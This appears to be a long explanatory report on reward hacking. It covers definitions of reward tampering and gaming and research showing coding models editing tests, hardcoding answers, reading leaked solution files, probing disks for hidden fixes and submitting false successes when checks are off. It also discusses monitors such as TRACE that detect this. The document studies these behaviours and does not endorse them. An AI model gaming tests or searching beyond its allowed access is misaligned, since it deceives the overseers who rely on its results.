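A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the observed reward, so if the episode is long enough to make the detour worthwhile, the optimal agent sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything. By the designer's standards, this is worse than standing still.

In the grid, the user's correction doesn't solve the problem. To get the highest reward, an agent that avoids the user has to flip only the diamond tile, and an agent that visits the user has to flip only the rock tile. The plan in the middle row is also tampering. The agent never touches the parameters, but it breaks the designer's condition by avoiding the correction, and the result is the worst of the three for the designer.

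The formal definition matches common sense here. The optimal plan puts all three objects in the goal area and gets a reward of 3 per step. With everything else unchanged, if the parameters had the values they would have had without the agent interfering with the tiles or the user, the diamond would contribute −1 and the rocks 2 in total, for a reward of 1. Controlling the parameters therefore added 2 points per step.

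### Fake diamonds

An agent can also leave the reward function as it is and feed it false information. To model this, Everitt and colleagues drop the assumption that the reward function sees the true state. It sees an observation instead, $O_t = O(S_t;\Theta^O_t)$. The new parameter $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the features that matter for the task show up in the observation, and it opens another path to the reward:

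$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

In their second grid, the agent sees only the four tiles above it and to its right, and the reward function uses the same view. The reward depends on the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. The intended solution takes two moves. The agent steps up, then right, pushing the grid's only diamond into the goal area, and then stays where it is.

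The grid also has a tile that adds a fake diamond to the agent's view each time the agent visits it. Everitt and colleagues compare these to pictures taped to a camera lens, since the fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes. Trying to add a fifth removes them all. The plan that earns the most reward is to collect four fakes and then walk to the goal area, where the unchanged reward function can count four diamonds in a grid that contains one.

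Ordinary behaviour also changes what a sensor shows, as when an agent turns its head, so the definition of reward input tampering has to exclude it. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with the input if it pushes the relationship between the world and the observation beyond its intended range of variation. They limit this relationship to the features of the world that matter for the task. Without that limit, the definition would miss an agent that holds a picture in front of its camera. The camera still faithfully shows whatever is in front of it, so its relationship to the complete state of the world hasn't changed, but its relationship to the diamonds, which matter for the task, has changed.

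An agent that shares a sensor with its reward function has a reason not to fake the sensor's readings, because doing so would also corrupt its own observations, which it may need to act well. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can block it without losing any information, so its net incentive to tamper is stronger.

The extreme version of this is the delusion box, from Ring and Orseau (2011), in which a highly capable agent builds a box around itself and its reward function and controls everything that goes in. Everitt and colleagues give the human example of people building ever more realistic virtual reality headsets, partly so that their own sense of reward responds as if they were somewhere more interesting.

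They also describe input tampering as a kind of gaming, in which an altered input makes the reward function give the wrong reward. This doesn't fit the distinction they draw elsewhere between gaming and tampering. Input tampering still belongs with tampering because the agent has interfered with part of the reward process, the input to the reward function.

### Who decides what the reward function is

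Everitt and colleagues qualify their account of reward function tampering by noting that nobody can identify it in an ordinary Markov decision process.

The rocks-and-diamonds grid can be described without mentioning reward functions. The settings of the two tiles are then part of the state, the reward is a fixed function of that larger state, and stepping on a tile is a legal move that makes rocks or diamonds more valuable. Described this way, the grid is like a board game with bonus squares, and an agent that flips a tile and collects everything is playing it well. The states, actions, probabilities and rewards are the same if we describe the tiles as representing the reward function instead. The behaviour counts as tampering only if we add that the tiles represent the reward function and that the agent wasn't supposed to step on them.

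Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) also acknowledge in *REALab* that tampering is hard to define precisely, even when intuitions about particular cases are clear. REALab is a simulated 3D world with no separate reward channel. The reward reaches the agent through physical objects that it can push or throw. In the main version, two blocks, a base block and an offset block, store the reward as the distance between them. The system writes a new reward by moving the offset block and reads it by measuring that distance.

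The agent can tamper with the reward in two ways, by moving the offset block or the base block. Suppose the base block is at position 0 and the true reward is 1, so the offset block is at 1. If the agent pushes the offset block to 4, it reads a reward of 4, but only until the system writes the next reward and puts the block back. If it pushes the base block to −3, it also reads 4, but the system keeps placing the offset block relative to the base block's original position, so every later reward the agent reads is 3 too high.

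Someone who sees the agent push a block can recognize this as tampering only if they know that the blocks store the reward and that the apples elsewhere in the room are the task. Kumar and colleagues build that knowledge into the set-up. One designer specifies the true reward, which the agent can't influence and which is used only to evaluate it. Another designer specifies the feedback that the agent learns from, which passes through the blocks. Researchers can compare the two to measure how far apart tampering has driven them.

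The other qualification is that the incentive to tamper vanishes if the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, because no change can raise it further. The path from the action through the reward function is still in the diagram, so a path doesn't prove that an incentive exists. Giving the maximum reward everywhere is not a useful fix, since the agent would have no reason to do the intended task either.

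### Does the source of a false reward matter?

Leike and colleagues distinguish reward gaming from reward tampering because the two need different fixes. They list four parts of the reward process that an agent might interfere with: the feedback that trains the reward function, the observation the function uses, the code that implements it, and the memory location that stores the resulting reward.

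A year earlier, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had deliberately made no such division. Their examples include the boat that circled a lagoon in CoastRunners, a house robot that stands in the shower because the water short-circuits its reward sensor, and an agent that hijacks its reward channel. In their model, a corruption function $C$ acts on the true reward in each state:

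$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

$\dot{R}(s)$ is the true reward in state $s$ and $\hat{R}(s)$ is the reward the agent observes. In most states, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. In the shower it turns every reward into 1, the maximum, and in the lagoon it turns a true reward of roughly 0 into a high score. The formula does not distinguish between a poorly written rule, a broken sensor and a sensor the agent broke, so it treats a hijacked reward channel like any other state in which the observed reward is wrong.

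The model ignores the source of the corruption because it is used to ask what an agent can learn about the true reward when some of its data may be false. Many learning methods cope with random noise because it averages out, but corruption doesn't, since the boat gets a high score every time it goes round. The answer is discouraging, and the argument for it doesn't depend on where the corruption comes from.

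If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, we can construct a mirror of any world in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption reverses the change, so that the agent observes the same rewards. The shower might be truly worth 1 in one world and 0 in the other, while the sensor shows 1 in both. The agent can't distinguish the worlds, so it behaves identically in both. Each step that earns a true reward of $r$ in one world earns $1-r$ in the other, so the agent's two totals over $t$ steps add up to $t$.

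The paper measures failure as regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows which world it is in. It uses the mirror argument to prove that, if any corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the highest worst-case regret any agent could have. A robot that leaves the shower to bake cakes still has this problem, because it can't rule out that the cake reward is the false one.

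An agent can do badly even when corruption is rare. The paper assumes that only a few states can be corrupt, that the agent can reach and stay in any state, and that many states have a high true reward. It compares an agent that maximises the observed reward with one that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. In some cases, both do almost as badly as possible. With 20 potentially corrupt states, the long-run regret can reach 0.95 per step out of a possible 1. The second agent fails because it cannot check which readings are false, so it settles on the state that looks best on the evidence, which may be a corrupt one.

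These results are a good reason to treat all false rewards alike when choosing how an agent should learn. As Everitt and colleagues noted in their 2017 paper, a method that works in the basic model does so regardless of the source of the corruption. But the source matters to a designer who has found a false reward and must decide what to fix. Rewarding the boat for finishing the race would help in CoastRunners but do nothing about a hijacked channel. Tom Everitt is an author of all three papers, so the difference reflects a change of question more than a dispute. By 2021, he and his colleagues were asking which agent designs lack a reason to tamper, and they explicitly left the problem of writing a good reward function to others.

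### Sorting the hard cases

Some cases are easy to classify under these definitions. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over. The reward function measured the height correctly, so this is gaming rather than tampering. The cases below are harder to classify, except the first, in which the pause did not change the search program's calculation.

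| Case | Path from action to reward | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Paused Tetris game | Button → paused game → memory → search program's total | Environment exploit |
| Robot hand in front of the camera | Arm → video → human judgement → learned reward function | Undecided |
| Code execution in Super Mario | Buttons → new code → score → reward | Tampering, but the kind depends on where the reward function begins |
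| Rats with electrodes | Lever → electric current → reward centre of the brain | Tampering only if the brain's normal wiring is the standard |
| GPS fault that reports arrival | Car's action → receiver → reported position → reward | Depends on whether the car causes the fault |

The robot hand in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) is harder to classify. The paper describes a way to train agents without a hand-written reward. A person watches two short video clips of the agent and chooses the one that looks closer to the goal. The system finds a reward function that best explains these choices and trains the agent on it. One robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

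The robot's behavior affected its reward through the human judgements that train the reward function, which is where feedback tampering would also occur. But this doesn't settle whether the robot tampered, because a real grasp earns reward the same way. The answer depends on whether the robot broke one of the designer's conditions or pushed the camera's view outside its intended range, and apparently nobody had specified those conditions or that range. One could argue that the hand affected the camera as a picture in front of the lens would, or that the hand belongs in the shot, the camera and the reward function worked as built, and the evaluator made a mistake. Krakovna and colleagues take the second view, presenting the case as specification gaming through inaccurate feedback and discussing tampering separately. That seems the more natural reading, but mostly because the robot had an innocent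 reason to have its hand there. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which would have made sense on either reading.

People have shown that a particular sequence of moves in some versions of Super Mario exploits a bug and lets the player run arbitrary code from inside the game. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a capable agent could use this bug to set its own score. Most people would call that tampering. Everitt and colleagues class it as reward function tampering, which fits if the game's scoring code is the reward function. But in a typical training set-up, like the Nintendo trainers described earlier, the reward function runs outside the game and reads the score from memory. The agent would then be giving the reward function a false score without changing the function itself, which is input tampering. The difference matters in practice because locking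 down the outside program would protect it from edits but not from a forged score. Leike and colleagues call such examples somewhat contrived, and think that good software practice may prevent them.

In a 1954 experiment, Olds and Milner placed electrodes in the reward centres of rats' brains and let the animals switch on the current by pressing a lever. The rats pressed it so compulsively that they forgot to eat and sleep. The word "wireheading" comes from this experiment. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) calls the delusion box a precise analogy to it, since in both cases an action directly increases the reward signal. Others use the word for different parts of the process. Everitt and Hutter, in *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning*, apply it to an agent that takes a shortcut through its reward sensor, while Everitt and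 colleagues later use it for interference with the reward function's code or output.

Everitt and colleagues list the rats as a real example of reward function tampering. The lever does bypass food and everything else that normally triggers reward in a rat's brain. But the rats didn't install the electrodes. From the experimenters' point of view, the lever was part of the environment and pressing it was a permitted action, much like the pause button. The case counts as tampering if the standard is the purpose of the rat's reward system, which is roughly to keep the rat alive and breeding, though no designer ever specified that purpose.

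*Defining AI wireheading* builds this dependence on a standard into its definition. Somebody wants an AI system to improve some property of the world, and a measuring system estimates that property. If the AI takes control of the measuring system instead of improving the property, it is wireheading. But if the measurement is the real goal, as it might be when two AI systems compete for the highest score in a game, the same behaviour is not wireheading. Armstrong (2019) makes this point in the title of a post, *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*.

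In the hypothetical GPS case, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving. Everitt and colleagues class this as input tampering, which is right if the car does something that makes the receiver misreport. But if the receiver has always given the wrong position in a certain tunnel and the car learns to park there, the car hasn't changed the relationship between its true position and the reported one. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent that visits wrongly rewarded states without influencing this relationship is gaming. On their definitions, then, the parked car is gaming its reward and the car that triggers the bug is tampering with it, even though a passenger would notice no difference.

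## Why one route to reward is easier than another

A path from an agent's actions to its reward shows only that a route may be open. Most agents have several open routes, and which one an agent ends up taking depends on four conditions:

- reach: whether the agent's actions can affect the reward process at all
- discovery: how likely the agent is to come across the route
- effort: how much work the route takes once the agent knows it
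- margin: how much more reward the route brings than the next best one

These conditions are a way to organise evidence that researchers have mostly gathered separately, not an established theory. Nobody has a general formula for weighing them against each other.

### Three routes in a failing game of Tetris

The numbers in this example are an illustration and don't come from any experiment. Suppose an agent has stacked its pieces badly. Each further step of play earns 0.1 and carries a 5% risk of losing, which costs 10 and ends the game. If $V$ is the expected total reward from playing on, then

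$$V = 0.1 - 0.05 \times 10 + 0.95\,V \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = \frac{-0.4}{0.05} = -8$$

The game lasts another 20 steps on average and the agent loses an average of 0.4 per step, so playing on is worth -8. Pausing earns nothing and risks nothing, so it is worth 0. Pausing is better only because the risk is high. If the risk per step is $r$, playing on is worth $0.1/r - 10$, which is positive whenever $r$ is below 1%.

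The game could also have a bug like the real one in Super Mario that lets players run their own code. With an 8-button controller, one exact sequence of 20 presses would corrupt the memory that the reward function reads, and the agent would receive +1 at each of the next 100 steps.

| Route | Presses needed | Chance that random presses hit it | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play on | Ordinary play | Certain | −8 |
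| Pause | 1 | 1 in 8 | 0 |
| Tamper | 20 | 1 in $8^{20}$, or about 1 in $10^{18}$ | 100 |

Without reach, the table would have no last row. A table for Murphy's search program would also lack that row, because the program's button presses couldn't affect the code that added up its total. In this example the reward function reads the console's memory, and button presses can change that memory.

A trial-and-error learner pauses because it is likely to discover pausing by chance. After ten random presses, it has a 74% chance of having paused at least once. Tampering takes a specific 20-press sequence, and after a trillion random attempts the learner's chance of having entered it is still less than one in a million. At 60 presses a second, it would enter the sequence about once in 12 billion years. The learner will therefore learn to pause and will almost certainly never learn to tamper. The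 StarCraft agents that ran out of their control zone also took the route that was easier to learn.

The odds are much better if the learner gets some reward along the way. If every correct press raised the reward a little, the learner could work out the sequence one press at a time, in at most 160 tries. Prior knowledge also helps. An agent that knows enough about the bug to get each press right half the time would complete the sequence about once in a million attempts. If it gets each press right 90% of the time, it would succeed about once in eight attempts.

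Effort is the work a route takes once the agent has found it. For an agent that maximises reward, 20 presses are worse than one only if they reduce the expected reward, for example through delay or risk. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting 20 steps and then collecting 100 rewards of 1 is worth only about 1.2 at the start. Without discounting, but with a 5% risk of losing at each of the 20 steps, tampering is worth about 31. Tampering still beats pausing in both cases. Effort therefore makes tampering less attractive in this example without ruling it out, and the difficulty of discovering the route is what protects the reward from a trial-and-error learner.

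The margin is the easiest condition for a designer to change here. If the designer caps the reward at 0 per step, the agent can lose points but never gain any. Playing on is now worth −10, because the 0.1 per step is gone. Pausing and tampering are both worth 0, so the agent has nothing to gain from the bug even if it knows the sequence. It will still pause, though, because the cap leaves pausing as attractive as before.

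### A planner that knows the machine

A planner with a good model of the console will choose to tamper if the model includes the memory that the bug changes and the planner can find the right sequence without trying all $10^{18}$. It could do this, for example, by reading the game's code and working backwards from the memory address it wants to change.

Murphy's program had an essentially perfect model of the game, but it built the input sequences it considered from chunks of his own play, so it would have been very unlikely to find a 20-press glitch that he had never performed. A planner's chance of finding a glitch therefore depends on how it searches as well as on how accurate its model is.

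Better knowledge and better search don't change which routes to reward exist or how much an agent gains by taking them. If an agent can find any route and follow it with little effort, the only limits left are whether a route exists and whether it yields enough reward to be worth taking. Researchers disagree about whether such an agent would tamper with its reward.

### What the agent already knows

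An OpenAI project in Minecraft allows a comparison between agents with different prior knowledge. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes a foundation model that learned to imitate players' key presses and mouse movements from about 70,000 hours of online videos. The researchers made an early-game model by training a copy further on videos of the start of the game. They then used reinforcement learning to train agents to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, with a reward for each item along the way.

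An agent starting from random settings got almost no reward. One starting from the foundation model reached a total reward of about 13, and one starting from the early-game model reached about 25 and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games.

Dharna and colleagues describe a glitch that an agent exploited in only one of these cases. If a player clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory although the player hasn't made it. The player can't use the item, but the reward function counted it as obtained. The agent that started from the foundation model learned to do this and collected the reward for a crafting table it didn't have, while the agent that started from the early-game model did not. The researchers attribute the difference to the early-game model having seen many people make crafting tables properly, which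 made it more likely to do the same.

The scoring rules make the glitch less attractive to an agent that knows more. A crafting table earned 1 point whether it was real or phantom, but only a real one leads on to pickaxes, a furnace and iron. The rewarded items up to an iron pickaxe add up to 24 points, so an agent that can get them loses most of its score by taking the phantom table. An agent that can't yet get any of the later items loses nothing. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that often reaches the later items will drop the glitch even if it finds it again.

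This is one comparison, and the explanation is the researchers' hypothesis. The accounts also differ somewhat. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers believe the glitch is the main reason the agent from the foundation model failed to learn even what it needed for a pickaxe. *Video PreTraining* reports that this agent learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, but got no further because of smelting. The two accounts may describe different stages or runs of the project.

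More knowledge can also lead an agent to an exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe a method called Motif, in which a language model's sense of what counts as progress in NetHack guided the training of an agent. The task was to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down in the dungeon. Motif's agent succeeded 40% of the time, which was unprecedented. But it stayed on the first level, where it looked for a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. This causes hallucinations that make every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance, and sooner or later one next to the agent looked like the Oracle. The reward function checked only what the screen showed. (This is close to reward input tampering, since the agent changed how the world appeared to the reward function.)

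Earlier agents had not found this trick in the same environment, and the researchers suspected that their agent did because it explored more thoroughly. So if no agent has exploited an environment yet, that is weak evidence that none can, especially if the next agent will search better.

Language models also need time to find an exploit. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text games and automatically recorded when a model used them. In one experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row, remembering the earlier games, while a file with the solution was hidden in a folder they could search. The models often played several games, and lost some, before they found the file. Once a model had used the file, it almost always did so again. This is what we would expect if the obstacle was finding the file, since reading it takes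 very little effort.

### Measuring effort by cutting reasoning short

Effort is hard to observe in a language model, because a model that has copied an answer can still write pages of reasoning to go with it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, propose a measure called TRACE that doesn't depend on how long or convincing the reasoning looks. They assume that models exploit a loophole when that is easier than solving the task. If so, a cheating model should be able to produce a rewarded answer long before the end of its written reasoning.

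The method works as follows:

1. Cut the model's reasoning off at several points along its length.
2. At each point, force the model to answer immediately. In the maths tests, the researchers drew five answers per point.
3. Work out the average reward of those answers and plot it against the share of the reasoning that the model was allowed to keep.
4. Take the area under this curve as the score.
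5. Flag the response as a hack if its score is above the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

The score is about 1 for a model that could have given a rewarded answer from the start, and about 0.1 for a model whose answers earn nothing until the last tenth of its reasoning.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained models on tasks with planted loopholes. In some maths problems, the correct answer appeared before the question, disguised as a problem number. In others, the grader accepted any negative number. One coding set-up included the solution with a request not to use it, and another accepted any program containing the word "else". To decide which responses were hacks, the researchers either swapped the leaked answer for a wrong one to see whether the model still succeeded, or scored the response with a grader that had no loophole.

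The detector TRACE was compared with a monitor, a larger language model that read the reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. Both were graded by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most hacks and raises few false alarms. On a small model trained on maths problems that all leaked the answer, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 and the monitor levelled off near 0.7. In the coding version, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. The monitor did badly partly because some hacks left almost no sign in the reasoning. For example, a model might work through a problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result.

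These results partly support the premise. The labels came from changing or removing the loophole, without considering effort, so the successful detection means that hacked answers in these experiments did need less reasoning. But the researchers chose loopholes that were easy to exploit, so the main results can't show what a model does when the loophole is harder to use.

In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the leaked answer with a small calculation of one to three steps, such as 3×3+3 instead of 12. With the plain answer, the model reached nearly full reward within a few training steps. Each added step of calculation made this take longer, but the model eventually got nearly full reward in every version. This makes sense because a loophole only has to be easier than the task, and even a three-step calculation is much less work than the original problem.

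The TRACE detector needs tasks that require reasoning and works less well where a model can guess, as in multiple-choice questions. If the original model already cheats, the detection threshold is too high. Wang and colleagues also expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach models to hack in a way that needs the whole text.

### Making the honest route harder

Another way to test the account is to make the task harder while keeping the exploit the same. Roth and colleagues did this with three puzzles, each at five levels of difficulty. In Wordle, for example, they allowed fewer guesses. The hidden solution file and a bug in the game's code were available at every level. For most models and puzzles, hacking became more common as the difficulty increased.

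Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, reports a similar result for longer tasks with software tools. In one task, extracting certain records from a large log file takes a model about eight tool calls. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model found a file of answers meant for the grader and finished in two calls. Some models that almost never used such shortcuts on the standard tasks used them on harder variants. Thaman concludes that the training of commercial models may suppress reward hacking only as long as the honest solution is manageable.

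*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) compares eight coding models on twenty tasks and finds that more of the models tend to attempt hacks on tasks at the edge of what they can solve. But it measures difficulty by how much the reward varies, and a hack that works in some runs and fails in others would also make the reward vary.

In the extreme case, an agent has no honest way to earn the reward. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took existing coding tasks and changed their tests so that no correct solution could pass. The one-off version altered a single expected result, so that a test might require a function for finding prime numbers to reject 7. The conflicting version added a second test that required a different result for the same input. The instructions told the models to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone and stop if the tests were wrong, so any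 pass meant that the model had cheated.

The tasks were 103 algorithm problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the rates were 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. On the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time.

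Effort may explain part of the pattern. The OpenAI models mostly beat the one-off tests by writing code that recognised the test and returned the required result. This alone doesn't work against two contradictory tests, which require a more elaborate trick, such as an object that compares as equal to everything or a function that counts how often it has run. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, which is about as easy in either version. This explanation fits the figures, since GPT-5's rate fell by 22 points between the versions and Opus 4.1's by only 4. But it rests on two models, and Zhong and colleagues didn't test it.

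Cheating also depended on the models' access to the tests. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, though the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only reduced cheating most for models like Opus 4.1 that relied on editing them.

Other results don't fit the four conditions as neatly, because some models cheated much less after changes that didn't make cheating harder. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, rewording the instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench version, letting the models stop and flag the task for a person cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

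The models in ImpossibleBench had finished training and received no reward during the tests, so they tried to pass only to the extent that training had given them a tendency to do so. The benchmark therefore measures how readily a model cheats when honest work cannot succeed, but not how much reward the model expects. This makes it difficult to argue that the option to stop reduced the margin by giving the models a better alternative.

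### Does the size of the reward matter?

*Why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, directly varies how much more reward cheating earns than honest work for one model, DeepSeek v4 Pro. The model had to write a function that recognises prime numbers. It could see the six tests, one of which wrongly listed 7 as not prime, and it could read the script that calculated the reward. In one version the reward was the fraction of tests passed, so honest work earned 5/6. In the other it was all or nothing, so honest work earned 0. The model cheated more in the all-or-nothing version, whether or not the instructions forbade cheating.

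The direction of the result is expected, since cheating added 1 in the all-or-nothing version and only 1/6 in the other. But the post also reports that the model's behavior depended on whether honest work earned any reward, not on how much. An agent that compared the rewards would respond to the amount, so the margin seems to affect this model in a cruder way than in the Tetris example.

The same post tested whether the model's cheating depended on whether it would work. DeepSeek had to make a chart load in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked, and the automated check of both requirements was temporarily switched off. In one run, the model met the time limit by spoiling the chart and submitted it anyway. The researchers reran the model many times from just before that decision. When they added a message that the check was on again, the model stopped submitting false successes.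 A message that the check was still off had at most a small effect, so adding a message about the check doesn't by itself explain the change. Spoiling the chart was equally easy in all the reruns.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) tracked the true reward of several small language models while they trained on a reward that they could cheat. Two of them began to cheat as their true reward levelled off, which suggests that they turned to cheating once they had stopped improving honestly. Two others began to cheat as their true reward dropped, but the cheating may have caused the drop.

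### Is the easiest route just the one the agent took?

The claim that agents take the easiest route to reward is circular if "easiest" means whichever route the agent took, because no result could then contradict it. The claim is testable only if someone measures how easy each route is without looking at which one the agent chose.

Some of the evidence passes this test. Wang and colleagues chose the number of calculation steps in the leaked answer before they trained the model, and Roth and colleagues set the number of guesses allowed in Wordle. In both cases the expected behaviour might not have appeared, but it mostly did. The TRACE score passes only in part, because it comes from the model's own behaviour, although the test for hacking is separate. Thaman's count of tool calls is useful as long as somebody also counts the steps in the honest solution.

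Some results seem to contradict this account. Zhong and colleagues expected that models might cheat more on harder tasks, but the models cheated more often on impossible versions of SWE-bench tasks that were originally easier. They suggest that a model may have to understand a complicated project even to cheat on it. This is consistent with the four conditions. No task in the set can be solved honestly, so the only remaining difference is how much effort the cheating takes. *Countdown-Code* offers a similar explanation for finding less hacking on harder coding problems. But these explanations came after the results, so relying on them would first require measuring how much effort cheating takes in a new set of tasks and predicting the cheating rates from that.

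A harder task can therefore raise or lower the rate of hacking. The rate rises if only the honest work gets harder, as in Roth and colleagues' puzzles, and it can fall if the exploit gets harder too. If a study reports only "task difficulty", readers can't tell whether the exploit also got harder.

The effort a route takes also depends on the agent. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that share the same design and early training. DeepSeek-V3, later trained mainly on examples, used exploits in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, later trained with reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9%. The tasks and shortcuts were identical, so the environment can't explain the gap. Reinforcement learning may have made R1-Zero better at finding shortcuts, or more inclined to use the ones it found. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the models differ in their whole later training.

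## Coding agents that can reach their own tests

In the Tetris example, tampering took 20 exact button presses that a trial-and-error learner would almost certainly never find. A coding agent is a language model that reads a task, then runs commands and edits files until it decides it has finished. It can often tamper with its grade in one command, because the tests that grade its work are usually files too, and an agent that can write to them can change the result without exploiting a glitch.

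### How tests grade a coding agent

Developers build most coding tasks from real software projects, as Yuntao Gui explains in *Coding or Cheating?* They pick a bug that someone has already fixed and rewind a copy of the project to just before the fix. The agent gets this copy and a description of the bug. The grader is a set of tests that fail on the old version and pass on the repaired one. If they also pass on the agent's version, the agent earns the reward.

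Rewarding coding agents for passing tests needs no human judge, so developers can use this method for very large amounts of training. But as Rogero points out in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), passing the tests is only a proxy for working code.

Coding changes all four conditions that make a route easy. Whether an agent can reach the tests depends on where the developers keep them. In SWE-bench, the agent works in a folder where it can read the test files, according to Thaman. Discovery is rarely an obstacle, because a model trained on a lot of code can recognize tests and predict where programmers put them. Changing an expected result takes about the same effort whether the bug is trivial or very hard to fix. If the reward requires every test to pass, an honest attempt that almost works gets no reward, which widens the margin between tampering and honest work.

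According to Gui's summary, a Berkeley team audited agent benchmarks in spring 2026 and found exploitable flaws in nearly all of them. The researchers built the exploits themselves, so the audit doesn't measure how often models exploit such flaws.

### Three ways to pass without fixing the bug

Suppose a program treats every fourth year as a leap year, so it wrongly counts 1900 as one. The tests check 1900, 2000 and 2024. An agent could make them pass in at least three ways without working out the correct rule.

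The agent could copy the fix from the project's version history. If the project was carelessly rewound to the buggy version, the history still contains later versions, including the one in which a person corrected the bug. The agent ends up with good code and leaves the tests alone. It exploits a missing rule in the environment, since nobody made sure that the history stopped at the buggy version.

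The agent could instead write code tailored to the tests, for example by adding an exception for 1900 and no other year. The tests are unchanged, but they don't cover enough cases to reveal the problem.

The agent could instead tamper with the tests, for example by changing the expected answer for 1900 or making the testing software report success regardless of what happened. The bug would still be there, and the test result would no longer depend on whether the program works.

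| Behaviour | Is the answer for 2100 right? | Do the tests still work as built? | Kind of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the later fix | Yes | Yes | Environment exploit |
| Special-casing the tests | No | Yes | Reward gaming |
| Editing the tests or forcing a success signal | No | No | Reward tampering |

Changing a test's expected answer is reward function tampering if the tests count as part of the rule that computes the reward. Forcing a success signal is closer to reward input tampering, because it gives the rule false input without changing the rule.

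How an agent cheats affects which checks can catch it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in which they could easily hardcode the test cases or edit the test files. To detect cheating, it used extra tests that the agents never saw, a check for edited files, and a language model as judge. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the extra tests improved detection very little. The extra tests would not expose an agent that copied a correct fix, because the copied code works.

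### Agents that look for the answer

Gui came across cheating by accident while looking for tasks that coding models solve only some of the time. When he read the transcripts, he saw models searching the project's records for the fix.

To study this, Gui used 20 tasks from three large projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler toolkit LLVM. Eight models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and other Chinese developers, attempted each task three times, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. He removed the later versions from the record, cut off the internet and let the agents read files but not change them. Because there was no fix to find, the experiment could record only attempts to find one.

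He sorted the attempts by how far they strayed from normal engineering work. In the mildest, the agent looked for later versions by ordinary means, such as reading another branch of the project. In more serious ones, it searched the raw storage beneath the version history for deleted versions. In the most serious, it searched the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or for the hidden tests. He did not count cases where a model browsed the project's full history with a routine command or remembered the fix from its training.

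Nearly every model tried to find an existing fix, usually after starting honestly and getting stuck. On one Linux task, DeepSeek's model reasoned that benchmarks often copy a whole project, so the fix might still be there. It searched the project's history, the network and the disk, found nothing, and went back to planning its own fix. On a video decoder task, a GLM model remembered that a fix existed and tried to download it. When that failed, it worked out the fix from the code.

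MiniMax M3.1 Flash made at least one suspicious attempt on nine of the last ten tasks, while Kimi K2.7 Code made one kind of query on one of them. Claude Opus 4.8 also made one kind of query on one task, out of all 20. Both Kimi and Claude were looking through installed software to solve a build failure, which Gui regards as ordinary engineering.

The study doesn't give the percentage of runs that contained an attempt, and some of the searches may have been innocent, since engineers also look through system folders. It also provides no evidence about special-casing or tampering, because the agents couldn't write to any files. Gui believes the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. That would explain why they kept looking where there was nothing to find, but he didn't train any models to test it.

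Other evidence suggests copying can be common when the answer is available. Gui cites an analysis by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, which found that one frontier model retrieved the existing fix in most of the tasks it solved. The model's score fell substantially when Cursor blocked access to the project history and the web.

### How the exploits divide by route

Thaman gives the most detailed breakdown by route, in a benchmark that covers more than coding. Its four families of tasks, each with six steps, are building a data pipeline, tracing faults through logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing a damaged dataset. Thirteen models worked on them with a command line and a Python interpreter, and their instructions did not mention monitoring.

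The software logged the files each model read or changed, and fixed rules sorted the suspicious runs into six categories. Thaman checked 50 of the flagged runs by hand and agreed with the label in 47. The table shows six of the models, on the standard tasks and on harder versions with the same shortcuts.

| Model | Exploits on standard tasks | Exploits on hard tasks | Most common routes |
|---|---|---|---|
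| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | None on standard tasks |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | Leaked answers, weak format checks |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | Skipped or forged steps, weak format checks |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | Skipped or forged steps, tampering |
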